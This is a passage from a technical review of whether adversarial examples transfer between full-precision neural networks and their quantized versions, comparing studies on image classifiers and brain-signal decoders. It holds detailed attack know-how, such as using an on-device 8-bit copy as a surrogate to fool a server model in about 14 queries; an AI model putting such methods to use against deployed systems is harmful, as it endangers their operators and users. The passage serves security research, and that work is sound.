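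*Defensive Quantization* (Lin, Gan and Han, 2019) measured how rounding activations to 3 bits changes the distance between clean and adversarial activations, relative to the size of the clean ones. The test used 128 CIFAR-10 images and their adversarial versions, passed through the first layer of a Wide ResNet (a standard image classifier). Rounding reduced this relative distance for small input perturbations and increased it once the perturbation budget exceeded about 3/255.

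One likely reason for the reduction is that activations are unevenly distributed. The network limits them to the range from 0 to 6, where 3 bits give levels 0.86 apart, and anything below 0.43 rounds to zero. If many activations are small, a slight change won't stop them from rounding to zero. At 8 bits the levels are only 0.024 apart, so the threshold of 3/255 doesn't apply, and rounding should absorb only much smaller changes.

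Buckets may explain why the accuracy of 8-bit models fell in steps in *David and Goliath*. The study crafted PGD inputs on full-precision networks, rounded them to the target's format and tested them on the quantized versions. On CIFAR-10 and on photographs of coffee plants, the accuracy of the full-precision and 16-bit models fell smoothly, and together, as the perturbation grew. The 8-bit accuracy dropped only after the perturbation passed a threshold for each step.

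Some of this could happen before the network computes anything. The pixels of a digital photograph already sit on 256 levels. If the 8-bit model's input uses the same levels, a change of less than half a level is rounded away, and a slightly larger one becomes a whole level. The steps would then depend on how the device encodes images rather than on anything inside the network. The pattern also didn't hold for every task. PGD inputs transferred much better on a third task, detecting whether a person is in the picture.

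Rounding the weights can also cancel an attack, as Bernhard and colleagues illustrate with a toy network. Suppose two inputs have weights of 0.52 and 0.48, and the attacker raises the first input and lowers the second by the same amount. The output rises slightly, but if both weights round to 0.5, the two changes cancel exactly. This is the same change in gradient direction, viewed at the level of individual weights, and the worked example already gives its size. At 8 bits these cancellations can't add up to much, because a gradient attack gains most of its effect from pixels with large weights, whose signs survive rounding.

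### Error amplification across layers

Perturbations that start small don't always stay small. Lin and colleagues explain this with the Lipschitz constant, which is the largest factor by which a function can stretch the distance between two inputs. For a network made of layers φ₁ to φ_L,

Lip(f) ≤ Lip(φ₁) × Lip(φ₂) × … × Lip(φ_L).

If each of 16 layers can stretch distances by a factor of 1.2, the whole network can stretch them by a factor of up to about 18. An arbitrary perturbation will usually grow by less, but an attacker picks the perturbation for its effect on the output.

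Value shift can shrink or amplify a perturbation, depending on how much the perturbation has grown. In the early layers, it may be small enough for rounding to absorb much of it. In later layers it is larger, so more activations cross a rounding threshold, and rounding starts to widen the gap between clean and adversarial activations. Lin and colleagues found that the relative distance between these activations increased from layer to layer in VGG-16, and increased faster at lower bit widths. On this account, rounding can block a weak transferred attack and help a stronger one, which may be why some researchers describe it as a defence and others as a weakness.

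When attacked directly with FGSM at 8/255, the full-precision Wide ResNet stayed 39.3 percent accurate, while versions trained with activations rounded to 5 and 4 bits were 30.2 and 19.0 percent accurate. Rounding had lowered their accuracy on clean images by less than one point. Inputs crafted on a separately trained VGG-16 showed the same trend, so the quantized models' own gradients were not the only cause. FGSM is a weak attack, though. PGD at the same budget reduced the full-precision network's accuracy to 1 percent, so rounding could hardly lower it further.

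If amplification is the cause, suppressing it should remove the penalty for rounding. Lin and colleagues tried this by adding a term to the training loss that pushes each layer's stretching factor towards 1. At the strongest of three settings for this term, the penalty disappeared. The full-precision network had 49.1 percent accuracy under FGSM, and the versions with 1 to 5 bits had between 49.8 and 51.8 percent.

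Keeping perturbations small inside the target weakened direct attacks but did not reliably stop attacks transferred from another model. On CIFAR-10, the network with the extra term and 1-bit activations correctly classified only 50 percent of PGD inputs crafted on a separate VGG-16 at 8/255, compared with 64 percent for an ordinary full-precision network. On photographs of house numbers, the protected network did slightly better than the ordinary one, at 60 percent against 58.

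## Do attacks transfer between 8-bit models and their full-precision originals?

Almost every attack that uses its full budget transfers between a full-precision model and an 8-bit version made by rounding it after training. Two teams found this on very different data. A third team reports poor transfer and perpendicular gradients, but its measurements suggest that the choice of attack caused most of the failures.

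### Transfer when the copy is only rounded

The fullest test is Rehman and Shafique's September 2026 study of brain-signal decoders, which uses the same attack to measure transfer in both directions between int8 and full-precision models and also compares the models' gradients. The recordings come from nine people who imagined one of four movements while 22 electrodes picked up their brain activity. The researchers trained two small networks, EEGNet and ShallowConvNet, from three random starts each, then derived every compressed model from those weights. The int8 models simulate rounding of both weights and activations.

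The table gives transfer efficiency for PGD at a budget of 0.005, where 1 means a transferred attack does as much damage as a direct one. The last two columns compare the gradients of the full-precision and compressed models. Sign agreement is the share of input values for which the two gradients have the same sign.

| Network and compression | Full to compressed | Compressed to full | Gradient cosine | Sign agreement |
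|---|---|---|---|---|
| EEGNet, int8 (PTQ) | 0.994 | 0.997 | 0.998 | 98.6% |
| EEGNet, 50% pruned | 0.963 | 0.928 | 0.921 | 86.1% |
| ShallowConvNet, int8 (PTQ) | 0.979 | 0.996 | 0.996 | 97.8% |
| ShallowConvNet, 50% pruned | 0.897 | 0.904 | 0.901 | 84.8% |

Quantization-aware training (QAT) made no visible difference. The QAT version of EEGNet had transfer efficiencies of 0.995 and 0.997 and a gradient cosine of 0.998.

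These cosines mean that int8 rounding turned the gradient by about 4 degrees in EEGNet and 5 in ShallowConvNet, while pruning turned it by 23 and 26. If the entries of two gradients follow correlated bell curves, the share of matching signs is 1 − θ/180°, where θ is the angle between the gradients. This gives 98 and 97 percent for the int8 models and 87 and 86 percent for the pruned ones, all within about a percentage point of the measured values. The int8 angles are larger than the half a degree in the earlier example, but that example had only one layer and left the activations unrounded.

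EEGNet's accuracy under attack fell to about 23 percent, which may have been low enough to inflate the transfer efficiency. ShallowConvNet is a better test because it was 42 percent accurate under direct attack. Its int8 version still gave ratios of 0.979 and 0.996. On both networks, transfer to and from the pruned models was also weaker than for the int8 models at every budget the researchers tried.

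These networks behave almost linearly over such small changes. In a pilot test, PGD did equally well with 10, 20 and 50 steps, and in the full test a single FGSM step came within a point of it. The first-order account should therefore apply, and the pruned models' transfer efficiencies are close to their cosines. But within a single type of compression, people whose models had better-aligned gradients did not consistently show better transfer, so Rehman and Shafique treat the gradient evidence as suggesting a cause, not proving it.

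The simulated int8 models also agreed with the Nvidia Jetson board about as often on adversarial inputs as on clean ones. For EEGNet, the simulation and the board gave the same answer on 97.4 percent of clean inputs and 97.8 percent of adversarial ones. For ShallowConvNet, the figures were 94.9 and 95.0 percent. The ShallowConvNet figures matter more because the board relied less on 32-bit arithmetic for that network than for EEGNet. The check covered only PTQ models from one of the three random starts.

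### The perpendicular gradients in *David and Goliath*

*David and Goliath* reports a cosine of 0.00 for two of its three tasks, which is hard to reconcile with a cosine of 0.998. The researchers took an eight-layer ResNet for CIFAR-10 and a small convolutional network that detects people from a standard benchmark for microcontrollers. For the third task, they replicated a published project that identifies diseases of coffee plants. They rounded the finished models to 8 and 16 bits under the rules of TensorFlow Lite Micro, Google's software for microcontrollers. The coffee task was the exception, with a cosine of 0.99 at both precisions.

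TensorFlow Lite Micro cannot compute exact gradients, so the researchers converted each integer model back to 32-bit floating point and took the gradient of the result. This removes the rounding of activations, so the comparison is between two floating-point networks whose weights differ only by rounding error. At 16 bits, the rounding steps are about 256 times finer than at 8 bits. Errors that small seem very unlikely to make two gradients as unrelated as a pair of random directions, and to do so on two tasks but not the third.

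The attack results also contradict the reported cosines. AutoAttack, a standard combination of four strong attacks, was run on the full-precision models, and the resulting inputs reduced the int8 models' accuracy to 9.8 percent on CIFAR-10 and 2.2 percent on person detection, the two tasks with a reported cosine of 0.00. Accuracy fell to a similar 9.5 percent on the coffee task, where the cosine was 0.99. If the gradients were perpendicular on CIFAR-10 and person detection, the inputs should have had little effect on those tasks.

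*David and Goliath* attributes the misalignment to different weights falling into the same rounding bucket, but an error in the conversion seems more likely. For example, if the two versions expected pixel values on different scales, the researchers would have been comparing gradients at very different inputs. The zeros are weak evidence about quantization until someone repeats the measurement.

### Attacks that stop at the boundary

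*David and Goliath* does find transfer failures, but they depend heavily on the attack. All the adversarial inputs in the next table came from the full-precision CIFAR-10 model. Without an attack, that model was 88.3 percent accurate and the int8 version was 87.5 percent accurate. The entries are accuracies under attack, so low numbers mean the attack worked. The second column instead gives the typical change to each colour value, in steps of the usual 256-level scale, calculated from the reported L2 distances.

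| Attack | Typical change, in 8-bit steps | Full-precision model | Int16 model | Int8 model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 0.4 | 6.6 | 46.1 | 78.4 |
| Carlini-Wagner, L2 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 34.2 | 75.7 |
| AutoAttack | 0.8 | 7.1 | 8.0 | 9.8 |
| Carlini-Wagner, L∞ | 1.2 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 5.6 |

The models are the same in every row, so quantization alone can't explain why one attack leaves the int8 model 78 percent accurate and another leaves it only 6 percent. The results split the same way on the other two tasks, where AutoAttack and the L∞ version of Carlini-Wagner left the int8 models at most 9.5 percent accurate, while DeepFool and the L2 version of Carlini-Wagner left them between 41 and 70 percent accurate.

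Input rounding probably explains part of this. If the int8 model takes pixels on the usual 256 levels, rounding erases changes smaller than half a step. DeepFool typically changes a value by 0.4 steps, so only about one value in six would change enough to survive rounding. AutoAttack changes nearly every value by about 0.8 steps, which rounds up to a full step, so its pattern reaches the network intact and slightly enlarged.

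Input rounding can't explain the int16 results, because 16 bits represent the adversarial changes almost exactly. The int16 model was still 46.1 percent accurate on DeepFool inputs, compared with 6.6 percent for the full-precision model. DeepFool stops just past the decision boundary, so shifting that boundary very slightly can put about half of its inputs back on the correct side.

GeoDA, an attack that uses only the predicted class, separates the two effects. It searches for the nearest point on the decision boundary, and its changes to CIFAR-10 images were several steps per colour value, far too large for input rounding to erase. On these altered images, the int16 model was 66.3 percent accurate and the int8 model 66.2 percent, compared with 11 percent for the full-precision model. The nearly identical accuracy at int16 and int8 suggests that GeoDA's inputs failed to transfer because they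 were too close to the full-precision model's boundary.

The researchers conclude that transfer depends on the pairing of attack and model. They also found that an attacker may do better by crafting inputs on the full-precision model than on the chip. The int8 CIFAR-10 model was still 82.3 percent accurate when Square Attack, which tries random square patches and uses the model's scores to guide its search, targeted it directly. Its accuracy was only 29.9 percent on inputs the attack had crafted on the full-precision model.

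### Surrogates built by querying the chip

Huckelberry and colleagues used the same CIFAR-10 and person-detection benchmarks and reached the opposite conclusion about transfer. Their attacker saw only the device's predicted class for each of 50,000 queries. Surrogates trained on those predictions agreed with their targets on 79 to 84 percent of inputs. They then used the surrogates to craft FGSM and PGD attacks with a budget of 8/255 and tested the attacks on 1,000 test images.

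The paper says that these attacks "transfer equally well" to the int8 and full-precision models. Elsewhere, it says that the attack becomes less effective on full-precision models, and presents this as proof that the attack exploits a weakness specific to quantized hardware. The contradiction is resolved by the paper's results in the table, which shows how many percentage points of accuracy each attack removed.

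| Task and attack | Int8 model | Full-precision model |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, PGD | 47.3 | 44.6 |
| CIFAR-10, FGSM | 35.3 | 33.7 |
| Person detection, PGD | 10.4 | 12.1 |
| Person detection, FGSM | 12.7 | 11.0 |

All four differences are under 3 points, and one has the opposite sign from the other three. With 1,000 images, sampling error alone is about 1.5 points for each accuracy under attack. The results therefore support the claim of equal transfer but not the claim of a hardware-specific weakness.

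The second claim rests on a comparison with other attacks. The surrogate attack outperformed Square Attack against the int8 CIFAR-10 model, where Square Attack lowered accuracy by only 5.2 points under an L∞ limit. Against the full-precision model, Square Attack lowered accuracy by 82.2 points and did far better than the surrogate attack. The surrogate attack performed about the same against both models, so the ranking changed only because Square Attack was more effective against the full-precision one. Huckelberry and colleagues also took the Square Attack numbers from *David and Goliath*, where the perturbations were of different sizes.

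They present equal transfer as a contradiction of *David and Goliath*, but their budget of 8/255 lets an attack change each input value by up to eight rounding steps. Changes that large survive input rounding and push most inputs well past the decision boundary. In *David and Goliath*, attacks that changed nearly every value by about one step also transferred well.

The attack did equal damage to both versions, so rounding gave the device no extra protection against an outside attack. This doesn't show that the same inputs fool both versions, because the researchers extracted surrogates from both the int8 and full-precision targets. On the slowest of three boards, the method's queries for CIFAR-10 would take 3.4 hours, compared with at least 67.8 hours for Square Attack.

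### From the published copy to the server

Hong and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on the risk to a server. They attacked a full-precision ResNet50, the server model, through a series of smaller device models, and did not test transfer in the other direction. Their 8-bit copy had its weights and activations rounded without further training. They used 1,000 test images, a perturbation budget of 8/255, and two attacks, FGSM and ten-step PGD. Their measure, the relative fooling rate, is the same ratio as transfer efficiency.

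They also ran the control that many studies lack, a second full-precision ResNet50 that they trained from scratch. The table shows the CIFAR-10 results.

| Model used as surrogate | Relative fooling rate, FGSM | Relative fooling rate, PGD | Average queries with a query attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit copy | 1.00 | 1.00 | 14 |
| Copy with about half its weights pruned | 0.90 | 1.00 | 15 |
| ResNet50 trained separately | 0.17 | 0.66 | 864 |
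| ResNet18 trained on the server model's outputs | 0.18 | 0.70 | 752 |
| MobileNetV2 trained separately | 0.21 | 0.72 | 656 |
| SqueezeNet trained separately | 0.11 | 0.45 | 1,508 |
| No surrogate | – | – | 3,047 |

On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, attacks from the 8-bit copy again scored 1.00 for both FGSM and PGD. Attacks from a separately trained network of the same design, ResNet50, scored 0.34 for FGSM and 0.74 for PGD. The obvious reason for the gap is that the 8-bit copy shares the original's weights.

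PGD removed all 92 points of the original CIFAR-10 model's accuracy whether it started from the 8-bit copy or from the original, so its perfect transfer ratio of 1.00 could not have shown a small difference between the two surrogates. FGSM left some of the accuracy intact, so a difference could show. It removed 60 points when it started from the copy and 61 when it started from the original. The ratio was also 1.00 for both attacks when the server model had undergone adversarial training.

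The last column measures a different attack, which sends queries to the server and uses the surrogate's gradient as a first guess at the server's gradient. The attacker gave up on an image after 4,000 queries. With the phone's 8-bit copy as the surrogate, the attack succeeded on every image, after an average of about 14 queries. Without a surrogate, it succeeded on only 28 percent of images. A server that bans users after a few hundred queries would stop most attackers who have no surrogate but almost none who have the phone's copy.

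#### Gradient similarity as a predictor

Hong and colleagues looked for a property that predicts which device models make good surrogates for attacking the server model. They computed the cosine similarity between the server model's and each device model's raw class scores, activations just before the final layer, and gradients with respect to the input. Gradient similarity was the best predictor. Quantized and pruned copies had the most similar gradients and were the best surrogates, while separately trained models with other architectures had the least similar gradients.

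Activations were a poor guide to transfer because two networks can learn the same features but store them in a different order, which makes their activations look unrelated. Some pairs can't be compared this way at all, because one network produces 256 activations and the other 1,024.

Transfer doesn't increase linearly with gradient similarity, at least for PGD. For models with a gradient cosine similarity below about 0.4, the relative fooling rate was between 0.1 and 0.25 for FGSM but between 0.3 and 0.8 for PGD. With a large budget, a strong attack can succeed even when its direction is far from the ideal one. Some evidence suggests that the link between gradient similarity and transfer is causal, since Hong and colleagues reduced transfer by fine-tuning the device model to have different gradients.

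#### Two commercial services

Amazon's SageMaker Edge, which prepared models for devices, produced versions that were functionally identical to the server models except for quantization and software libraries. Attacks succeeded nearly 100 percent of the time with fewer than 20 queries.

Attacks transferred much less well with Google's AutoML. The team used it to build a server model and a device model for CIFAR-10, then reconstructed the device model from its file to approximate its gradients. The device model's relative fooling rate was only 0.14 for FGSM and 0.10 for PGD. Ordinary networks the team had trained itself scored 0.03 to 0.05 for FGSM and 0.07 to 0.13 for PGD, so with PGD the official device model did no better than these networks.

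Hong and colleagues blame the server's image format, which accepts only whole-number pixel values and so rounds away small changes. This could explain why their query attack failed, because that attack relies on tiny test changes. It explains PGD's failure less well, because PGD's budget allowed changes of eight whole steps. The service may have built two models that weren't closely related, or the reconstructed gradients may have been poor. Either way, a vendor can't assume that the models in a server-and-device pair behave like a model and its quantized copy.

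### When the 8-bit copy has been retrained

One result in *A Tale of Two Models* (2022) is hard to reconcile with results elsewhere. Hao, Awatramani and colleagues looked for inputs that fool an int8 model while the original still classifies them correctly, so that the vendor's own checks miss the attack. Their baseline, ordinary PGD, amounts to a transfer test from int8 to full precision.

In one study, only about 48 to 69 percent of the adversarial inputs that fooled an 8-bit model also fooled its full-precision original. The study quantized three ImageNet classifiers (ResNet50, MobileNet and DenseNet121) to 8 bits, then gave each two rounds of quantization-aware training (QAT) on 20,000 images. The attack ran for 20 steps with a budget of 8/255, on images that both versions had classified correctly. It fooled the int8 models 98.4 to 98.7 percent of the time, but on 30.2 to 50.9 percent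 of the images, depending on the network, it fooled only the int8 model.

For ResNet50, the transfer rate works out to about 59 percent. Hong and colleagues found complete transfer with the same architecture, kind of photographs, budget and direction. Both teams used PGD, and neither stopped the attack when an image crossed the decision boundary. More steps would not have closed the gap, because the share of images on which only the int8 ResNet50 failed levelled off after seven steps.

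The int8 models differed in how closely they matched their originals. Hong and colleagues' ResNet50 was 75.3 percent accurate on ImageNet both before and after rounding. Hao and colleagues' int8 ResNet50 was 2 percentage points less accurate than its original, and on 8.1 percent of unaltered images one version was right and the other wrong. They also observed that longer training made the two versions disagree more without making the int8 model more accurate.

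Retraining is therefore a plausible cause, but other experiments show that it doesn't always reduce transfer. Attacks transferred almost perfectly for the QAT version of EEGNet. Hong and colleagues fine-tuned a full-precision ResNet50 on CIFAR-10 for 200 passes through the data, without compressing it, and tested how well attacks on it worked against the original. The relative fooling rate fell from 0.82 to 0.54 for FGSM but stayed close to 1 for PGD. ImageNet has 100 times as many classes as CIFAR-10, so small changes to the weights may alter more of the boundaries between classes. A direct test would be to round one ImageNet model and measure transfer before and after the two rounds of QAT.

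Among the differences between these studies, the attack's stopping point has the strongest evidence of affecting transfer. *David and Goliath* varied the attack while keeping the models fixed, and int8 accuracy ranged from 6 to 78 percent. Input rounding adds to the effect when the attack's changes are smaller than one pixel step. The best available explanation for the gap between Hao and colleagues' results and Hong and colleagues' results is how far the 8-bit model had drifted from its original, though this rests on comparing two separate experiments. The type of data appears to matter much less, since transfer was nearly complete for both brain signals and photographs when the copy was only rounded and the attack used its full budget.

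## What changes when precision falls to four bits or fewer?

Attacks transfer less reliably between a full-precision model and a quantized one at 4 bits or fewer than at 8 bits. It is much less clear whether the coarser rounding causes this. Few networks stay accurate at 4 bits or fewer unless they are trained at low precision, so researchers have mostly compared a full-precision network with one that was also trained differently.

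### Networks trained at 1 to 4 bits

Bernhard and colleagues trained a full-precision network on CIFAR-10 and another on SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers. For each dataset they also trained eight low-precision networks of the same design. Four had only their weights rounded, to 1, 2, 3 and 4 bits respectively, and the other four had their activations rounded as well. The first and last layers kept full precision. The paper does not state whether the networks began from the same random weights.

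Adversarial inputs crafted on the full-precision CIFAR-10 network were tested on the networks with quantized weights and activations. The table below gives accuracy in percent, so lower numbers mean a more successful attack. The first results column shows the white-box attack on the full-precision network. FGSM, BIM and SPSA had a perturbation budget of 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, just under 8/255.

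| Attack crafted on the full-precision network | Full precision | 1-bit | 2-bit | 3-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 89 | 79 | 87 | 88 | 88 |
| FGSM | 12 | 58 | 41 | 40 | 40 |
| BIM | 7 | 64 | 32 | 38 | 26 |
| SPSA | 0 | 64 | 28 | 38 | 23 |
| Carlini-Wagner, L2 | 3 | 64 | 38 | 41 | 32 |
| ZOO | 0 | 77 | 84 | 76 | 83 |

Bernhard and colleagues call this transfer poor, and it is worse than the near-total transfer to 8-bit copies. But transferred BIM examples still cut the 4-bit network's accuracy from 88 to 26 percent. A direct BIM attack cut it to 6 percent, so the transferred examples caused 76 percent of the direct attack's accuracy loss, a transfer efficiency of 0.76. The efficiency was 0.68 for the 2-bit network and 0.65 for the 3-bit network.

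These numbers need a control, which the study lacks. The nearest substitute is the pair of separately trained full-precision ResNet50s that Hong and colleagues tested at nearly the same budget. Between those networks, PGD transferred with an efficiency of 0.66 and FGSM with only 0.17. For the low-precision networks, BIM transferred about as well as PGD had, and FGSM transferred much better, at 0.68 or 0.69. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different architectures, but it gives no sign that 2-bit to 4-bit precision reduced transfer below what separate training alone would produce.

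The results in the other direction make rounding seem even less likely to be the main cause. This table shows the full-precision CIFAR-10 network's accuracy on inputs crafted on six of the low-precision networks.

| Network used as surrogate | FGSM | BIM | SPSA | Carlini-Wagner, L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1-bit weights and activations | 82 | 88 | 81 | 77 |
| 2-bit weights and activations | 45 | 30 | 57 | 29 |
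| 3-bit weights and activations | 49 | 38 | 42 | 25 |
| 4-bit weights and activations | 46 | 32 | 33 | 36 |
| 1-bit weights only | 33 | 20 | 29 | 14 |
| 4-bit weights only | 47 | 31 | 34 | 39 |

The network with 1-bit weights and unrounded activations was the best surrogate for the full-precision network. It beat all seven other low-precision networks on each of these four attacks, and did so on SVHN too. If coarse weights stopped attacks from transferring, this network should have been among the worst. The training method may matter more than the coarseness of the weights. The 1-bit weights came from Binary Connect, while the 2-bit to 4-bit networks came from DoReFa-Net, which changes more than the number of levels.

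Rounding the activations to 1 bit as well gave the worst surrogate by far. For FGSM and BIM, this is partly because the attacks failed on the surrogate, leaving it 66 percent accurate, a symptom of gradient masking. But SPSA, which estimates gradients from the outputs, cut the surrogate's accuracy to 16 percent and still left the full-precision network 81 percent accurate. So SPSA found weaknesses in the surrogate that the full-precision network mostly didn't have.

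### High-confidence attacks

Bernhard and colleagues tried confidence settings κ of 5, 10, 15, 20 and 25 to push Carlini-Wagner inputs further past the surrogate's decision boundary, and reported the setting that transferred best. They conclude that poor transfer affects this attack less than the others.

On SVHN, Carlini-Wagner inputs from the full-precision network left the 2-bit to 4-bit networks 23 to 27 percent accurate, compared with 53 to 55 percent for BIM. On CIFAR-10, Carlini-Wagner had no advantage in this direction, as the first table shows. BIM could change each pixel value by at most 0.03, whereas successful Carlini-Wagner inputs changed individual values by up to 0.07 on CIFAR-10 and 0.11 on SVHN, although their total change, measured by L2 length, was smaller than BIM's.

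ZOO minimises nearly the same quantity as Carlini-Wagner, but with estimated gradients. The team left its κ at 0, so the attack could stop just past the decision boundary. It fooled the full-precision CIFAR-10 network every time, with an average L2 change of 0.72, but the 4-bit network still classified 83 percent of those inputs correctly. Carlini-Wagner left the same 4-bit network 32 percent accurate, and the inputs that fooled it had an average L2 change of 0.82. A slightly longer step past the boundary probably explains most of the difference, as it did for the 8-bit models in *David and Goliath*.

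### Nearly perpendicular gradients

To explain the weak transfer, Bernhard and colleagues measured the average cosine between the loss gradients of their CIFAR-10 networks. They describe the values as "relatively close to 0", whether they compared a full-precision network with a low-precision one or two networks of different low precisions. The values were closest to zero for the networks with 1-bit weights and activations.

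Rounding alone seems unlikely to explain this misalignment. In the idealized calculation for random weights, 4-bit rounding gives a cosine of 0.988 per layer, or about 0.92 across the seven rounded layers of these nine-layer networks. Rounding the activations would lower the cosine further, but probably not to anywhere near zero. Two networks that learned different weights can easily have gradients with a cosine near zero without any rounding.

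Near-zero cosines are also hard to reconcile with the damage that the transferred attacks did. Transferred FGSM inputs more than halved the 4-bit network's accuracy. A direct Carlini-Wagner attack needed an average L2 change of 0.60 to fool that network. FGSM's change had an L2 length of 1.65, but FGSM uses only the signs of the gradient. If the gradient's entries follow a bell curve, about 80 percent of that length counts towards raising the loss. On the first-order account, an FGSM input from another network would then need a gradient cosine of roughly 0.45 to fool the 4-bit network on a typical image.

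Either the cosines on many images were well above the average, or the gradient at the original image poorly predicts what happens a full step away. Hong and colleagues' results suggest the second, at least for iterative attacks, since PGD often transferred between their networks when the gradient cosine was below 0.4. A low cosine is therefore weak evidence that a model is safe from transfer.

### Weak transfer at 16 bits

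In *Properties that allow or prohibit transferability of adversarial attacks among quantized networks*, Shrestha and Großmann (2024) tested a wider range of precisions. They trained the image classifier ResNet20 on CIFAR-10 at full precision and at 1, 2, 4, 8, 12 and 16 bits, rounding weights and activations with DoReFa-Net. They also trained a small network for handwritten digits at the same precisions. Each test used 1,000 images that both the surrogate and the target classified correctly, and they averaged the results of three runs. Attacks transferred poorly between bit widths, which they attribute to gradient misalignment and value shift, as Bernhard's team did.

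If those explanations depend on rounding, they can't apply at 16 bits. Sixteen bits give 65,536 levels, so for activations between 0 and 1 the levels are about 0.000015 apart. That spacing is far too small to erase or magnify an attack, so something else must make the 16-bit network differ from the full-precision one.

Separate training is the most obvious possible explanation. *On Adversarial Robustness of Quantized Neural Networks Against Direct Attacks* (2024), a follow-up study from the same project, confirms that the quantized and full-precision networks were all trained from scratch, so no quantized network was a rounded copy of a full-precision one.

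DoReFa-Net itself is another possible explanation, though, because it does more than round. It limits activations to the range from 0 to 1 at every bit width. At every width except 1 bit, it also passes the weights through a curve before rounding, which squeezes large values together and rescales the weights to lie between −1 and 1. At 1 bit, it keeps only each weight's sign and multiplies it by the layer's average absolute weight. The 16-bit network therefore had both the activation limit and the squeezed, rescaled weights.

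The accuracies suggest that these changes, or other differences in training, had a real effect. On clean images, the full-precision ResNet20 was 89.1 percent accurate, the 16-bit version 84.2 percent, and the 1-bit version 83.4 percent. So 4.9 of the 5.7 points lost at 1 bit were already lost at 16 bits, before rounding became coarse.

Direct attacks in *On Adversarial Robustness of Quantized Neural Networks Against Direct Attacks* support the same conclusion. FGSM with a budget of 0.05 left the full-precision ResNet20 11.9 percent accurate. Among the quantized versions, accuracy under attack rose with each increase in precision, from 13.7 percent at 1 bit to 36.7 percent at 16 bits. If rounding were protecting these networks, accuracy should fall as precision increases. The digit networks did show that pattern, but even there the 16-bit network kept 48.0 percent accuracy, compared with 33.7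 percent at full precision.

The 12-bit and 16-bit networks provide a cleaner comparison, because both had the same rescaling and little rounding. Shrestha and Großmann describe transfer between bit widths as poor and make no exception for this pair. If transfer between these two networks is also poor, separate training is the main remaining difference that could explain it. The study has no second full-precision network as a control and no network with DoReFa-Net's rescaling but no rounding, so it cannot isolate the effect of the method.

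A second experiment gives some further support to the explanation based on separate training. Shrestha and Großmann used the ResNet20 networks to attack two other designs, also at every bit width: ResNet44, a deeper network of the same family, and an unrelated 11-layer network. Attacks transferred no better to ResNet44 than to the unrelated network, so a shared architecture evidently didn't help much when the networks were trained separately.

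#### Differences between the five attacks

The choice of attacks also made weak transfer likely. Shrestha and Großmann ran Carlini-Wagner with κ = 5 because most images became unrecognizable at higher settings. However, the follow-up lists an average L2 change of only 0.11 for this attack on the full-precision ResNet20, compared with 2.74 for FGSM. It seems the Carlini-Wagner attack could have been much stronger without making the photographs unrecognizable, so its failure to transfer at that size is weak evidence about quantization.

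The Boundary Attack transferred poorly even though its changes were large, averaging 2.39 in length on the same network. It starts with a random image that the surrogate already gets wrong and moves it towards the original for as long as the surrogate's answer stays wrong. A likely reason for the poor transfer is that the attack finishes close to the surrogate's boundary, as GeoDA did in *David and Goliath*. Shrestha and Großmann argue instead that moving towards the original image is the wrong direction for transfer, but the target receives only the finished image, so the route to it can't matter.

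The fourth attack, the Jacobian saliency map attack (JSMA), changes a few influential pixels by a large amount. It also transferred poorly, perhaps because separately trained networks depend on different pixels.

Universal perturbations did better than FGSM. Shrestha and Großmann built each one by running FGSM on one image after another and adding up the changes. For the ResNet20 tests they allowed a total budget of 0.1, twice what they gave FGSM alone, so the comparison isn't equal. They justify the larger budget by arguing that images with a universal perturbation stay recognizable at perturbation sizes where FGSM's images do not.

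On average, universal perturbations transferred best from the 1-bit ResNet20 and worst from the full-precision one. The ranking of surrogates was almost the same against ResNet44 and the 11-layer network. An attacker could therefore measure transfer among their own low-precision networks to choose a surrogate for a target they have never seen.

By contrast, Bernhard and colleagues' network with 1-bit weights and activations was the worst surrogate they tested. The difference may arise because universal perturbations built from FGSM steps need a surrogate on which FGSM works. FGSM cut the 1-bit ResNet20's accuracy to 13.7 percent, but with a somewhat smaller budget it left Bernhard and colleagues' network at 66 percent. The universal perturbation from the 1-bit ResNet20 was also the most effective of the seven against the network it was built on, so it may have been a stronger pattern.

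### Different precisions of the same architecture

*Double-Win Quant* (2021) uses a network that can change precision after training. It argues that choosing the precision at random during training and use can make quantized networks much more robust. This depends on attacks being less effective at a precision other than the one they were made for. *Quantization Aware Attack* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2023) cites it among the studies that found poor transfer across precisions of the same architecture.

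This finding shows that separate training can't be the only cause of weak transfer at low precision, because a network that switches precision doesn't learn a separate set of weights for each one. The network's training may still have contributed, since it combines adversarial training with changing precision, which is quite different from rounding an ordinary finished model.

Yang and colleagues tested the general claim of poor transfer on ImageNet, using ResNet-18 and the larger ResNet-34. Their quantizer, Additive Powers-of-Two, spaces its levels unevenly. They attacked with the momentum iterative method (MIM), which steadies its steps by carrying over gradients from earlier ones, and allowed changes of up to 16/255. The entries here are attack success rates in percent, and all the targets are versions of ResNet-34.

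| Surrogate | 32-bit | 8-bit | 5-bit | 4-bit | 3-bit | 2-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34, 32-bit | 100.0 | 99.2 | 78.8 | 79.6 | 79.6 | 76.7 |
| ResNet-34, 2-bit | 87.3 | 89.0 | 98.1 | 99.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| ResNet-18, 32-bit | 83.3 | 82.1 | 76.8 | 78.0 | 76.8 | 78.2 |
| ResNet-18, 2-bit | 80.8 | 81.0 | 79.5 | 82.8 | 84.8 | 89.2 |

Attacks from the 32-bit ResNet-34 transferred almost completely to the 8-bit version. Success dropped by 20 points at 5 bits and hardly changed between 5 and 2 bits. If rounding error were the cause, we would expect success to stay close to 100 percent at 5 bits and fall towards 2 bits.

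Attacks made on the 2-bit surrogate fooled the 5-bit network 98.1 percent of the time, which is even stranger. In the earlier example of a single unit, rounding to 5 bits gives weights with a cosine similarity of 0.997 to the originals, while rounding to 2 bits gives only about 0.8. By that measure, the 5-bit network should behave much more like the 32-bit network than like the 2-bit one.

Training history would explain the grouping if the 8-bit network stayed close to the 32-bit weights while the networks with 5 bits or fewer shared a longer course of retraining. Attacks would then transfer well within each group and less well between them. Attacks made on the 32-bit ResNet-34 did only 2 points better against the 5-bit ResNet-34 than attacks made on the 32-bit ResNet-18. Even if the 5-bit network started from the 32-bit ResNet-34's weights, little of the advantage from that shared starting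 point remained.

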